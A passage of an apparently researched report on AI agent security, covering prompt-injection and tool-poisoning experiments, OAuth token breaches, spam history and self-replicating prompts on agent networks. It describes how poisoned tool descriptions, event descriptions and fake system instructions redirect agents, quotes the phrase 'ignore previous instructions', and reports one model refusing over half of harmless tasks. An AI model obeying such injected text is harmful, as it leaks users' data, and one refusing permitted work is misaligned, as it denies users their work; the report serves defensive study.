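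Their remedy repeats AT&T's. A request from one agent to another has separate fields for instructions and data, and software keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction field. In tests with 949 attacks per model, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the two fields. However, the researchers controlled all the agents. Under A2A, the agents may belong to different companies, each of which would have to rely on the others to put text in the correct field.

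Some tasks don't suit this design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the necessary steps are sometimes in the untrusted text. If the user says "do what the organiser's email asks", a planner that can't read the email can't make a plan. Policies are also hard to write for agents that operate a screen. It is clear what `send_mail` does, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

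CaMeL is also vulnerable to tool poisoning, because its planner has to read the tool descriptions, which Peters-Gill and colleagues count as trusted information. A malicious calendar server could use its description to add a recipient to the plan, and only a policy on recipients would stop the message. SS7 has the same weakness, since a separate channel doesn't protect anyone from a stranger who can write to it. Users would still need to know who wrote their MCP servers.

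### Are more capable models easier to steer?

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) also tested tool poisoning, and their results seemed to show the problem getting worse as models improved. They used 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers. They added a tool with a poisoned description to the list that the model read, made an ordinary request and recorded the model's tool calls. An attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to do what the poisoned description asked, so the poisoned tool itself never had to run.

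Across 1,348 test cases and 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. They succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Models almost never recognised an attack and refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. The most effective attacks changed a detail of the call, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which tool the model chose. These succeeded 46.7% of the time.

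Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they were better at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage. Reasoning made all four sizes of the model more vulnerable, raising the rate for the 32-billion-parameter version from 23.7% to 58.5%. The evidence about size is weaker because the rates did not rise steadily as the models got larger. With reasoning on, they were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%, from the smallest version to the largest.

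Weak models can also look secure because they can't carry out the attack. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite followed only 2.1% of injected instructions without CaMeL, but it completed just 27.8% of its ordinary tasks. GPT-4.1 completed 78.4% of the tasks and followed 36.1% of the injected instructions. The much newer GPT-5.5 completed 86.6% and followed none. Greater capability may therefore have made models more vulnerable until training against injection began to outweigh that effect.

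Other results from 2026 partly support this. Developers publish some of them in system cards, which report how they tested a model. VentureBeat took figures for a browser agent from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results from testing three versions of GPT-5.6 against a model that OpenAI trained to carry out attacks. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, independently tested 19 models that could use a command line. Google DeepMind ran the hardest test. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had sixteen AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts.

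| Source | Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser | 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| TechRepublic, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of attempts |
| Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026 | 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% on average, from 3.2% to 41.9% by model |
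| Peters-Gill and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in teams of agents, without CaMeL | 1.5% and 0% of test cases |
| Kurakin and colleagues, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon without Google's external defences | 13% of scenarios within 150 tries, 34% within 320 |

The rows aren't comparable. Some are based on single attempts, while Kurakin and colleagues count a scenario as lost if any of up to 320 tries succeeds. Their attacks also had harmless aims, such as logging a health reading when the user had asked to book a tutor. They therefore test whether the model obeys the wrong person when its training to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, because stronger attacks might succeed. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in their tests, so its low rate may partly reflect excessive caution.

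Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, the rate fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not on sale at the time. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a test by the security company Gray Swan. Google's models also improved against the full attack. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted it in 1% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10% and Gemini 4 Argon in 66%.

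So more capable models are no longer generally easier to steer, but they aren't generally harder to steer either. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash do well on standard tests of ability, yet each resisted in only 1% of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios. Among Nguyen and colleagues' 19 models, those with better scores on a general knowledge test tended only weakly to be more secure (a correlation of −0.28). The most likely explanation is that resistance depends on how much effort a developer puts into it and doesn't come automatically with ability.

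All these newer tests put the malicious text in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a file or a tool's answer. None repeats MCPTox's test of tool descriptions, and results from one kind of test may not apply to the other. Attacks designed for tool answers almost never worked when Wang and colleagues moved them into tool descriptions.

More capable models make better attackers. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario. When Argon attacked another copy of itself, the defending copy did so in 87% of scenarios. A developer's published rate may therefore become outdated when attackers gain access to a stronger model, even if the defending model stays the same.

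A low attack success rate also protects less than it seems to when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, which is the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker who sent 20 invitations would succeed at least once 54% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a text that fails once will often fail again, but attackers can also learn from their failures. Retrying doesn't help an attacker get past a correctly written parameterised query.

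### Which of the old remedies carry over

Limits on what a program may do transfer well to AI agents, because they work regardless of how the model interprets the text. CaMeL's fixed programs limit tool calls in the same way that a sandbox limits access to files.

Methods that clean the input don't carry over well to AI agents. Antivirus programs and Microsoft's kill bits could identify a particular harmful file. David C warns that blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is much less useful, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. More advanced filters help against attackers who don't adapt, and Anthropic's safeguards made a large difference to its browser agent. These defenses are worth using, as spam filters are, but they don't make it safe to give an agent a tool that would be disastrous if a stranger controlled it.

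Labels are useful when ordinary software enforces them. CaMeL labels every value with its origin, and the software that runs the program can block a call based on those labels. When only the model reads the label, the model is less likely to obey the wrong text, but it still can. Nguyen and colleagues found that stricter instructions in the prompt cut the attack rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a difficult set of cases, but their attacks came from fixed templates. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that an adaptive attacker would undo much of that reduction.

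David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, an assistant that had read a stranger's invitation could no longer search the user's mailbox, since the stranger has no right to. It also couldn't send the reminder from the user's account unless the user or a program had already chosen the recipients and wording.

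## Early 2026: the comparison with the uncontrolled spread of OAuth apps

The assistant in the calendar-and-mail example can send mail because the user once signed in to the mail provider and clicked "Allow". People had used the OAuth standard to give other software access to their accounts this way long before AI agents existed. Many companies lost track of which apps their employees had given access, and by early 2026 security specialists expected agents to make this problem much worse.

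Before OAuth, apps used to ask for the user's password, as Security Point Break's *The App You Forgot About Is Still Reading Your Email* explains. OAuth replaces the password with a token limited to certain scopes, such as reading the calendar. A token often expires within hours, but the app can usually renew it without asking the user again, so the permission lasts until somebody revokes it. Aaron Parecki, who has helped develop the standard for years, told Security Point Break that designers made permissions last this long to spare users repeated prompts. An employee who tries a scheduling app for a week may leave it with access to a work mailbox for years.

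### From user consent to administrator approval

On 3 May 2017, many Gmail users received what looked like an invitation from a contact to open a Google Doc. The link led to an app that asked for access to their Google account. If they agreed, it sent the same message to their contacts. Google ended the campaign within an hour and reported that it had reached fewer than 0.1% of users (Google, 2017). Gmail had about a billion users, so Threatpost put the number of victims at up to one million. IBTimes UK's *Google was warned of Google Docs phishing technique 6 years ago* cites the email-security company Agari's count of 3,016 affected organisations.

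The attacker didn't need anyone's password, so changing passwords would not have helped. Google stopped the worm by revoking the app's access for everyone at once.

On 6 July 2017, two months after the worm, Google gave administrators a way to choose which outside apps could access their company's data, but companies had to turn it on. Nadkarni (2017), in *Manage access to third-party apps with new G Suite security controls*, presented it partly as a defence against malicious apps. Grechko, Hennessey and Clinton, who work at Okta, a company that sells identity systems, recall in *Controlling Cross-App Data Sprawl in Google Workspace* that for many years the big office platforms let users approve apps by default and offered the tools for controlling this only to customers with premium licences.

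Attackers kept using the same trick, now known as consent phishing. Microsoft (2020) warned about it that July, as more people worked from home. In October, Simons (2020) presented Microsoft's publisher verification and its policies controlling which apps users could approve. Grechko and colleagues describe later attacks that posed as an update to an email filter, a warning from Google's developer support and a file about a July bonus. One fooled staff at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals.

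Microsoft changed its defaults only in 2025. In July and August, it began requiring an administrator's approval before an outside app could read Microsoft 365 users' files and sites, unless their company had set its own policy (Microsoft, 2025). It extended the rule to email and Teams content in October and November, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*. In June 2026 Microsoft started extending the rule to contacts and tasks, but permissions users had already given continued to work (Microsoft, 2026), so forgotten apps could keep their access.

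Requiring administrator approval can also block legitimate uses. Okta refuses new apps by default and has blocked thousands of attempts by its own staff to connect them to Google Workspace. The vast majority were for scripts that employees had written themselves, for example to extend Google Sheets. Okta had to make approval easy because the policy would otherwise have mostly stopped people from doing useful work.

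### How close MCP is to OAuth apps

In *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, Parecki (2025) proposed changes to how MCP used OAuth, and the maintainers adopted them that June. In a passage of the post that BMann Consulting's *Article* quotes, Parecki also warned that every AI tool would need data from every other application in a company. Employees would have to click through many consent screens for access that, in Parecki's view, the company's IT administrator should be granting.

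Okta researchers reached a similar conclusion in June 2025 in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025). In the remote MCP servers they examined, an agent received all the access its user had. An administrator using Atlassian's official server, for example, could not let agents edit wiki pages without also letting them change tickets in Jira, its work-tracking system. The researchers expected attackers to steal the passwords and keys that developers were creating for agents, and broad access to make each theft more damaging.

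Nudge Security, which sells software for finding and controlling such connections, made the comparison explicit in February 2026. Its post, republished by Security Boulevard as *MCP Security*, describes employees connecting agents through the same OAuth steps they already use for other apps. Nudge warned that unused permissions would pile up and that an attacker who broke into a remote MCP server could gain its access to customers' systems.

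For a remote server that uses OAuth, the two cases are almost identical. The user sees the same kind of consent screen, and the service issues the same kind of token, which an administrator can revoke in the same place. If the user in the example had chosen a third party's mail server, that company would hold tokens for all its customers' mailboxes. Similarly, a company that runs an assistant on its own machines may hold tokens for every service its users have connected.

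Nudge's claim that most MCP connections rely on OAuth is doubtful. Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on only 30% of the remote servers they scanned. *Only 8.5% of MCP Servers Use OAuth* (Dumbris, 2026) cites a study of more than 5,200 servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys. Dumbris promotes a gateway as the solution, but the 8.5% figure is plausible if the study included many local servers.

### What happened at Salesloft Drift and Vercel

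If MCP connections behave like OAuth apps, forgotten access should accumulate, and a break-in at one supplier should expose many of its customers. The evidence for the second prediction is much stronger.

Drift was an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, offered connections to 58 other products, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts. The theft went as follows:

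1. An attacker had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025 and studied the company's systems, as The Record reports from an investigation by the security company Mandiant.
2. The attacker entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.
3. Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, who investigated for Google, found that the attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud-service keys.

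Google estimated that the theft might affect more than 700 organisations. The thieves also used other tokens to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, so customers who had connected Drift to services other than Salesforce were also at risk.

Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, described the attack in detail. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent hours working out how it was organised. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job. Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn of the theft until 23 August.

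The attacker stole Drift's tokens from storage without needing to manipulate the chatbot. The same theft could have happened to any supplier with that many connections.

The breach that Vercel disclosed on 19 April 2026 is a closer parallel to AI agents. Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. One of its employees used AI Office Suite, a product from the start-up Context.ai whose AI agents could act in a user's other accounts. Trend Micro traces the breach to password-stealing malware at Context.ai around February.

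In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud environment, shut the environment down and informed the one customer it had identified as affected. It learned only in April, partly through information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. According to its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have permitted.

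According to Vercel (2026), the attacker next took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then their Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. These held customers' environment variables, settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys. The attacker could read the variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel informed a limited group of customers and warned that the break-in at Context.ai might affect hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations.

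Neither company's account mentions MCP or prompt injection. The agents mattered because they were the reason the employee had given Context.ai such broad access.

A third case followed in June. Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors, discovered that an intruder had used Klue's connections to reach customers' data in Salesforce and other sales systems. The victims included the security companies Huntress and Tanium, according to *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026).

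Nudge published its warning two months before Vercel disclosed its breach, but the Drift breach had already made the prediction easy. Winterford and colleagues wrote before Drift and were right that broad access would make thefts worse. However, they were mainly worried about fixed keys and recommended OAuth as the safer choice. OAuth is generally safer, but attackers stole OAuth tokens from both Drift and Context.ai.

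Some later thefts fit the comparison less well. In November 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were stealing access tokens for AI services so they could use the models. Those tokens give access to a language model, not to the mailboxes and files that its users have connected.

### Forgotten permissions and the limits of approval

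There is less evidence that forgotten permissions caused these breaches. In a sponsored article, reposted by Digitpatrox as *Shadow AI & OAuth sprawl*, Push Security supposes that the Vercel employee tried the Context.ai tool briefly and forgot about it. Vercel says only that the employee used the tool. In the Drift case, Mandiant had found one victim that might have been a former customer, but had not confirmed this when CyberScoop reported on the case. In a Russian headline, Antipov (2026) blamed the Klue breach on one forgotten Salesforce token.

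Surveys show that companies are worried, but don't measure how many old permissions those companies have. In a survey by Material Security, which sells a product that monitors OAuth permissions, 80% of security leaders called unmanaged permissions a critical or significant risk, while 45% did nothing to monitor them at scale.

Administrator approval would probably have prevented the Vercel breach. Push Security notes that a setting in Google's administration panel could have stopped employees from connecting new apps on their own, and Google had offered a control of this kind since 2017. But approval would not have stopped the Drift theft, because companies such as Cloudflare had chosen Drift deliberately. In that case, the useful defences limit where a stolen token works or for how long. Cloudflare recommends accepting a supplier's token only from expected network addresses, and started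 replacing the secrets for its own connected services every week.

*Enterprise Managed Auth* (Parecki, 2026) recommends a central version of administrator approval for MCP. It describes employees connecting an assistant to one tool after another while an administrator wonders how many connections exist and who authorised them. Under Enterprise Managed Auth, the company's identity provider, the system employees log in through, takes part in each connection. A company wiki would give an assistant a token only after the identity provider approved the connection, so the administrator could see and control every such connection in one place.

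This method is better than relying on hundreds of separate apps to build their own controls, and it would probably have caught the Vercel employee's choice of "Allow All" if the services involved had supported it. It builds on Cross-App Access, which was proposed by Okta, a company that sells identity providers. The method would do little against a break-in at an approved supplier like Drift. People who connect an assistant to a personal mailbox also have no administrator to protect them.

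### Local servers that leave nothing to revoke

An administrator can review only connections that leave a record. WorkOS's *The tools that caught shadow IT can't see MCP sprawl* (2026) argues that companies can't find unapproved MCP servers with the tools they used to find unapproved web apps, because those tools monitor network traffic and many MCP servers run on an employee's computer and exchange messages with the agent there. WorkOS sells access control for MCP. In October 2026, it disclosed unauthorised access to one of its internal tools.

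WorkOS's argument is right about the messages between the agent and the server, but a local server often has to contact an outside service too. If the calendar server fetches events from an online calendar, the company may see that traffic, though it will look much like the traffic from an employee opening the calendar. If the employee signed in through OAuth, the calendar service will also record the permission. A server that uses a fixed key leaves no such record, and one that only reads files on the laptop needs no permission from any service.

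Fixed keys are also easier to steal and harder to cancel. Winterford and colleagues found that Claude's desktop application and the code editors Cursor and VS Code stored keys in settings files that, by default, any user of the same computer could read. They also cite research by the security company GitGuardian, which scanned code repositories listed in an MCP catalogue and found that 202 of them, or 5.2%, contained at least one secret. Google could cut off the 2017 worm centrally, and Salesloft and Salesforce could do the same for Drift, but somebody has to find and replace each fixed key individually.

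It is unclear how many unapproved servers companies have. WorkOS cites a survey by Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing connections between programs. Only 14.4% of organisations in the survey reported that all their agents had passed a full security review before going live. The figure covers agents of every kind and relies on what companies know about their own systems. WorkOS recommends recording each tool call at the point where the agent makes it, which would also show what a local server had done. This works only if the employee's agent reports its activity to the company.

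### Permissions that are safe separately and dangerous together

Suppose the company in the calendar-and-mail example is careful. It lets the assistant read the calendar but not change it, and send mail but not read the mailbox. The two permissions are still dangerous together:

| Access | What a malicious invitation could achieve |
|---|---|
| Reading the calendar only | The assistant reads the invitation and the user's other appointments, but has no tool for sending them to anyone |
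| Sending mail only | The assistant never reads the invitation |
| Both | The assistant can email the user's appointments to the stranger |

Those appointments might include a medical visit or a job interview.

An ordinary scheduling app might hold the same two permissions, but it would combine them only in ways its developer had programmed. The assistant decides how to combine them as it works, and a stranger's text can influence that decision. An administrator would therefore have to consider combinations of permissions. Ten servers make 45 pairs, not counting the different tools on each server or attacks that need three servers. The set of permissions can also grow during a task because the July 2026 version of MCP has applications keep their earlier scopes when they request more, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains.

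WorkOS quotes a researcher at the security company Akto who describes a different change, in which unapproved AI tools used to expose a company's data and now also act on it. But the Google Docs worm was already sending emails from its victims' accounts in 2017. The worm was designed to do this, whereas someone who writes an invitation can try to redirect a legitimate assistant that the user installed for another purpose.

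### What a scope can't express

Scopes are often too broad. Abhishek Agrawal, Material Security's chief executive, complained to Security Point Break that OAuth has no scope that limits access to the last six months of email. A narrower scope would reduce what a thief could take from a supplier like Drift and what a misled assistant could leak.

It would not ensure that the assistant follows the right person's instructions. Suppose the company goes further and allows the assistant to send mail only to the guests of Thursday's meeting. The user asks it to send the guests the room number. The organiser has written in the event's description that assistants should tell all guests the meeting is cancelled, and the assistant does so. It used a valid token, read the right event and wrote to the right people, but it sent the organiser's message instead of the user's.

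This is another case of the confused deputy problem. The token shows that the user allowed the assistant to send mail, perhaps months ago, but not that the user wanted this message. That depends on what the user asks for at the time, so a scope granted in advance can't settle it. The software around the model would have to tie each call to the user's request, as CaMeL does.

MCP protects the token itself fairly well. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Sean Lynch argued that MCP's main advantage over giving an agent a command line is that it keeps sign-in outside the context window. If the model never sees the token, a stranger's invitation can't make it reveal the token. But the invitation could still get the assistant to use the token on the stranger's behalf.

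## 2026: the comparison with early email and spam

In the calendar-and-mail example, a stranger has to send a meeting invitation to get text in front of the assistant. An agent that takes on work from other companies' agents is easier to reach, because its purpose is to receive messages from strangers. Email has the same purpose. Anyone who knows an address can write to it, and for decades senders could type any name they liked as their own.

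A2A starts from a better position than email did. One agent finds another by fetching its agent card from a web address, and the encrypted connection confirms which domain the card came from. The receiving agent's operator can also require credentials from callers. But an operator may let anyone in, and a domain name costs only a few dollars. *A2A security*, a guide from Tyk, which sells software for managing such connections, warns that an attacker can easily set up an agent that claims to analyse data but steals it.

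### From open relays to signed email

Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). *It Was Always Email* recounts that Jon Postel first specified the protocol in 1981 and revised it in 1982. The sending server stated who a message was from, and the receiving server had no way to check. This mattered little on a network of a few hundred research computers whose operators largely knew each other.

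Many servers were also open relays, which forwarded mail from anyone to anyone. This helped messages get through when connections were unreliable. By the mid-1990s spammers were using open relays to hide where their messages came from and to make other people's machines deliver them. Sendmail, then the most common mail-server program, began refusing to relay for strangers by default only in 1998.

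Sending email cost so little that spam could be profitable even if almost nobody responded. In 2008, researchers who had infiltrated the Storm botnet counted 28 attempted purchases from nearly 350 million messages advertising a pharmacy. Around 2010, when spam was at its peak, security companies estimated that it made up about nine in ten emails.

The first widespread defences screened messages by source or content. From 1997, blocklists named servers that sent spam, and from about 2002 many filters learned from past mail which words were typical of spam. *Email was into agents before they were cool* (Farley, 2026) describes another defence, graylisting, in which the receiving server refuses a message at first and accepts it on a second attempt. This works because legitimate servers always try again and spammers' servers usually don't.

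Standards for checking the sender came later:

| Standard | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (2006) | The sending domain has authorised the server that delivered the message | The reader may see a different domain in the "From" line |
| DKIM (2007) | A domain signed the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts since | The signing domain may also differ from the one the reader sees |
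| DMARC (2012) | The domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | The domain's owner may be a fraudster |

DMARC also lets a domain's owner tell receiving servers whether to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail. Amoroso and Garcia-Tobar (2026) report in *Leveraging DMARC in the Context of the Modern AI and MCP-Enabled Enterprise* that most large organisations have published a DMARC record, but fewer tell servers to reject failing messages. A big company may send mail through hundreds of services, some of which its security staff don't know about, so a strict policy could block its own invoices.

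In February 2024 two large mailbox providers, Google and Yahoo, finally began requiring bulk senders to use all three standards, make unsubscribing easy and keep spam complaints low. Google applied its rules to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users. Senders could still comply while using their DMARC record to ask receivers to deliver messages that failed the check.

A message can pass all three checks and still be fraudulent. A criminal can register a domain one letter away from a bank's and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly. Someone who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can send messages with the supplier's valid signatures. Mailbox providers therefore kept their blocklists and filters and added the new checks. Farley, who writes for the newsletter service Buttondown, considers it unrealistic now even for technical people to run their own mail server, which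 leaves them dependent on a few large gatekeepers.

### Proposals for agent identity

*Agents Need a Public Square*, an essay Asimov's Addendum published a little over a year after A2A's launch, makes the fullest comparison with email. It says A2A "closely resembles how email works". Messages go straight from one party to the other, with no company in between to trust or pay, and an agent at airbnb.com benefits from the trust people already have in that domain.

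The essay compares A2A with email because both lack a way to discover strangers, not because of spam. Email can't supply the address of somebody the sender has never heard of, and A2A can't find an unknown agent. The author thinks this is a likely reason why the largest A2A registry lists only 100 publicly accessible agents, while one catalogue lists about 3,000 remote MCP servers. The author proposes letting agents broadcast requests, such as one for the cheapest flight to Miami, and collect offers, and has built a prototype on Nostr, a social-media protocol in which users identify themselves with cryptographic keys. The author accepts that attackers could broadcast too.

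If there are only about 100 public agents, spammers have little reason to write to them. Email also had few problems with spam while its users were mostly researchers, so A2A's quiet first year is poor evidence about what will happen if it becomes popular.

Amoroso and Garcia-Tobar are more concerned with impersonation. In a June 2026 report published by DigiCert, they suggest "DMARC for agents". Agents would sign their messages, receivers would check each signature against the sender's domain, and a policy would determine whether messages that failed were rejected or sandboxed. They concede that agents would also need limits on what they may do and monitoring while they run. DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, would probably gain from the proposal, as would Garcia-Tobar, who advises the company and founded ValiMail, an early seller of DMARC services.

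The proposal suits A2A better than MCP, the protocol in the report's title. In the calendar-and-mail example, the assistant contacts the mail company at a known address over an encrypted connection, and the user has already signed in, so there is little doubt about which server is answering. The danger is in the text that the server passes on, and the server's signature would be valid even if that text contained a malicious instruction.

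M3AAWG, the email industry's anti-abuse group, has made a similar request. In its *Comment on Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, it asked the US standards agency NIST for guidance on authenticating and encrypting messages between agents, to stop an agent with few privileges from posing as another and secretly passing instructions to a more powerful one. It also asked for formal security analysis of MCP and A2A. Authentication would stop forged requests, but it would not have stopped the attack on CaMeL in which a hidden instruction reached the messaging agent, because the coordinating agent that passed it on was genuine.

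Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a related problem in A2A. A malicious agent in conversation with another can hide instructions among its ordinary requests and replies. It would pass an identity check at the start of the conversation because it is the agent the victim expected.

*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper by Tang and Saadé (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, also discusses identity but doesn't use email as a precedent. Tang and Saadé point out that logs usually connect an action to an account, whereas an agent may act for several people and pass parts of a task to other agents. An investigator would have to reconstruct who authorised what at each step. They compare the records this requires to a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. Tang said in an interview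 (Institute for Security and Technology, *Q&A*, 2026) that the paper did not examine in depth how agents from different developers interact.

Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, has joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs, according to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*. Its DNSid system would give each agent a lasting identity by linking it to an existing domain name with cryptographic proof. Cerf wants to know what authority an agent has, where that authority came from and who is accountable for it. Innovation Labs belongs to Identity Digital, which runs domain registries and would benefit if agents needed domain names, but it promises not to hold the registration data itself.

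Cerf also doubts that agents can rely on natural language alone. CircleID's *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google* (2026) reports that at a conference on 30 June, he argued that ambiguity would make coordination between machines unreliable and predicted a return to formal protocols. Cerf was concerned about misunderstanding, not attacks, but precise formats could also help against attacks. For example, a field that accepts only a room number can't carry an instruction to forward the user's mail.

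### What happened on Moltbook

The history of email suggests four predictions for agents:

1. Strangers will impersonate agents that others trust.
2. Unwanted messages will multiply because sending them costs almost nothing.
3. Authentication will come into general use only after the abuse has started.
4. A few large companies will end up deciding which messages get through.

The best early test is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Most of its members run on OpenClaw and post through the site's API. It grew from 149 agents on 30 January to over 27,000 by 5 February, according to *Agents in the Wild* (2026). Moltbook doesn't use A2A and a single company controls it, so it is more informative about the first two predictions than about the fourth.

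Impersonation was easy from the start. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers browsed Moltbook like ordinary users and within minutes found a key that let them read and change its entire database. The database held access tokens for 1.5 million agents. An outsider could have used these to take over any account with a single request, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* explains. Moltbook has since fixed the flaw, which was an error in one hastily built website rather than a weakness of agent networks in general.

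Another of Wiz's findings is closer to early email. The site couldn't tell whether an account belonged to an AI agent or to a person with a script, and it didn't limit how many accounts anyone could register. Only 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Many of these accounts apparently saw little use. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and found about 185,000 active agents.

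The second prediction was also largely accurate. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) examined 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. On 31 January, one account published 4,999 posts in a single minute. That account and another, probably run by the same operator, together published 7,179 spam posts, about 3% of the sample. Some contained fake system instructions for other agents to upvote posts and follow accounts.

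10a Labs classified 18.28% of all posts as harmful, but most of these were in a category for manipulative language, which 10a Labs warns may include harmless discussion. Only 1.48% were explicitly malicious, and a security specialist reviewed these by hand. They included requests for secret keys, commands that would install unknown software, and an offer of free access to Claude through a server that could have read every prompt. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents complied.

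Moltbook did add checks on accounts after the abuse, but within days. The site added a puzzle for new posts in early February. A person can solve it by hand or with a language model, so it doesn't reliably distinguish agents from people. It also can't show whom an agent works for.

A2A's designers acted earlier than email's, adding signed agent cards while public A2A agents were still rare. However, the signatures are optional, and nobody appears to have published a count of the operators that use them. Email's experience suggests that the important date is when receivers start refusing unsigned messages. SPF and DKIM had existed for more than fifteen years when Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to use both.

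There is little evidence yet for the fourth prediction. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported Moltbook's sale to Meta in March. Meta's Vishal Shah said that Moltbook's team had created "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Decoder, but Wiz had found no such verification on the site a few weeks earlier. Still, a company that controlled a widely used registry could decide which agents others would trust, much as Gmail's rules affect who can send bulk email.

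Filtering also favours large companies. A provider with a billion mailboxes sees a new spam campaign sooner than one with a thousand, and the same would apply to a company that screened messages for millions of agents. Agents that contact each other directly under A2A don't need such a company, as Asimov's Addendum points out, but each operator then has to filter messages alone.

### Messages that spread by themselves

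Unlike spam, which somebody has to keep sending, a worm uses the machines it infects to spread further. On 2 November 1988, the Morris worm spread across the internet without anyone having to open a message, by exploiting flaws in network software, including a mail server, and by guessing passwords. It infected an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet.

The ILOVEYOU worm, which appeared in May 2000, spread through an email attachment disguised as a love letter. When someone opened the attachment on a Windows computer with Outlook, the program sent copies to everyone in their address book. It infected more than ten million computers. Authentication would not have helped much, because the messages came from the recipients' friends and colleagues.

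A self-replicating prompt is text that persuades a language model to do something unwanted and to include the same text in messages to other agents. It would work by persuasion, like ILOVEYOU, but like the Morris worm it would not need a person to open anything. In March 2024, researchers from the Technion, Cornell Tech and Intuit demonstrated one, which they called Morris II, on email assistants they had built for the purpose.

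Moltbook looked like a good place for such a prompt to spread, since each agent's posts become input for others. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) warned that a single injection could pass through the whole network. It cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injections in the site's first 72 hours. But one actor was responsible for most of them, which suggests that someone was posting repeatedly, as a spammer would, rather than that the text was copying itself.

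A self-replicating prompt keeps spreading only if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. If it succeeded as often as OpenAI's test attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77% of attempts), each infected assistant would have to send it to at least 27 others for the outbreak to grow. An assistant that could write to a whole address book might reach that many, but not one that could reply only to the person who wrote to it.

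The real threshold is probably higher than 27, because the model has to copy the text accurately as well as follow its instructions. But millions of assistants may use the same model, so a text that works unusually well on one will probably work on many. By contrast, the people who received ILOVEYOU differed in how suspicious they were.

Microsoft responded to ILOVEYOU in June 2000 with an Outlook update that blocked attached programs and warned users when other software tried to send mail. For agents, warnings about sending would work better than blocking attachments, since the harmful part of a self-replicating prompt is ordinary text and hard to block. A limit on how many new people an assistant may write to in a day would slow an outbreak whatever the message contained.

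### Phishing, and what its defences predict

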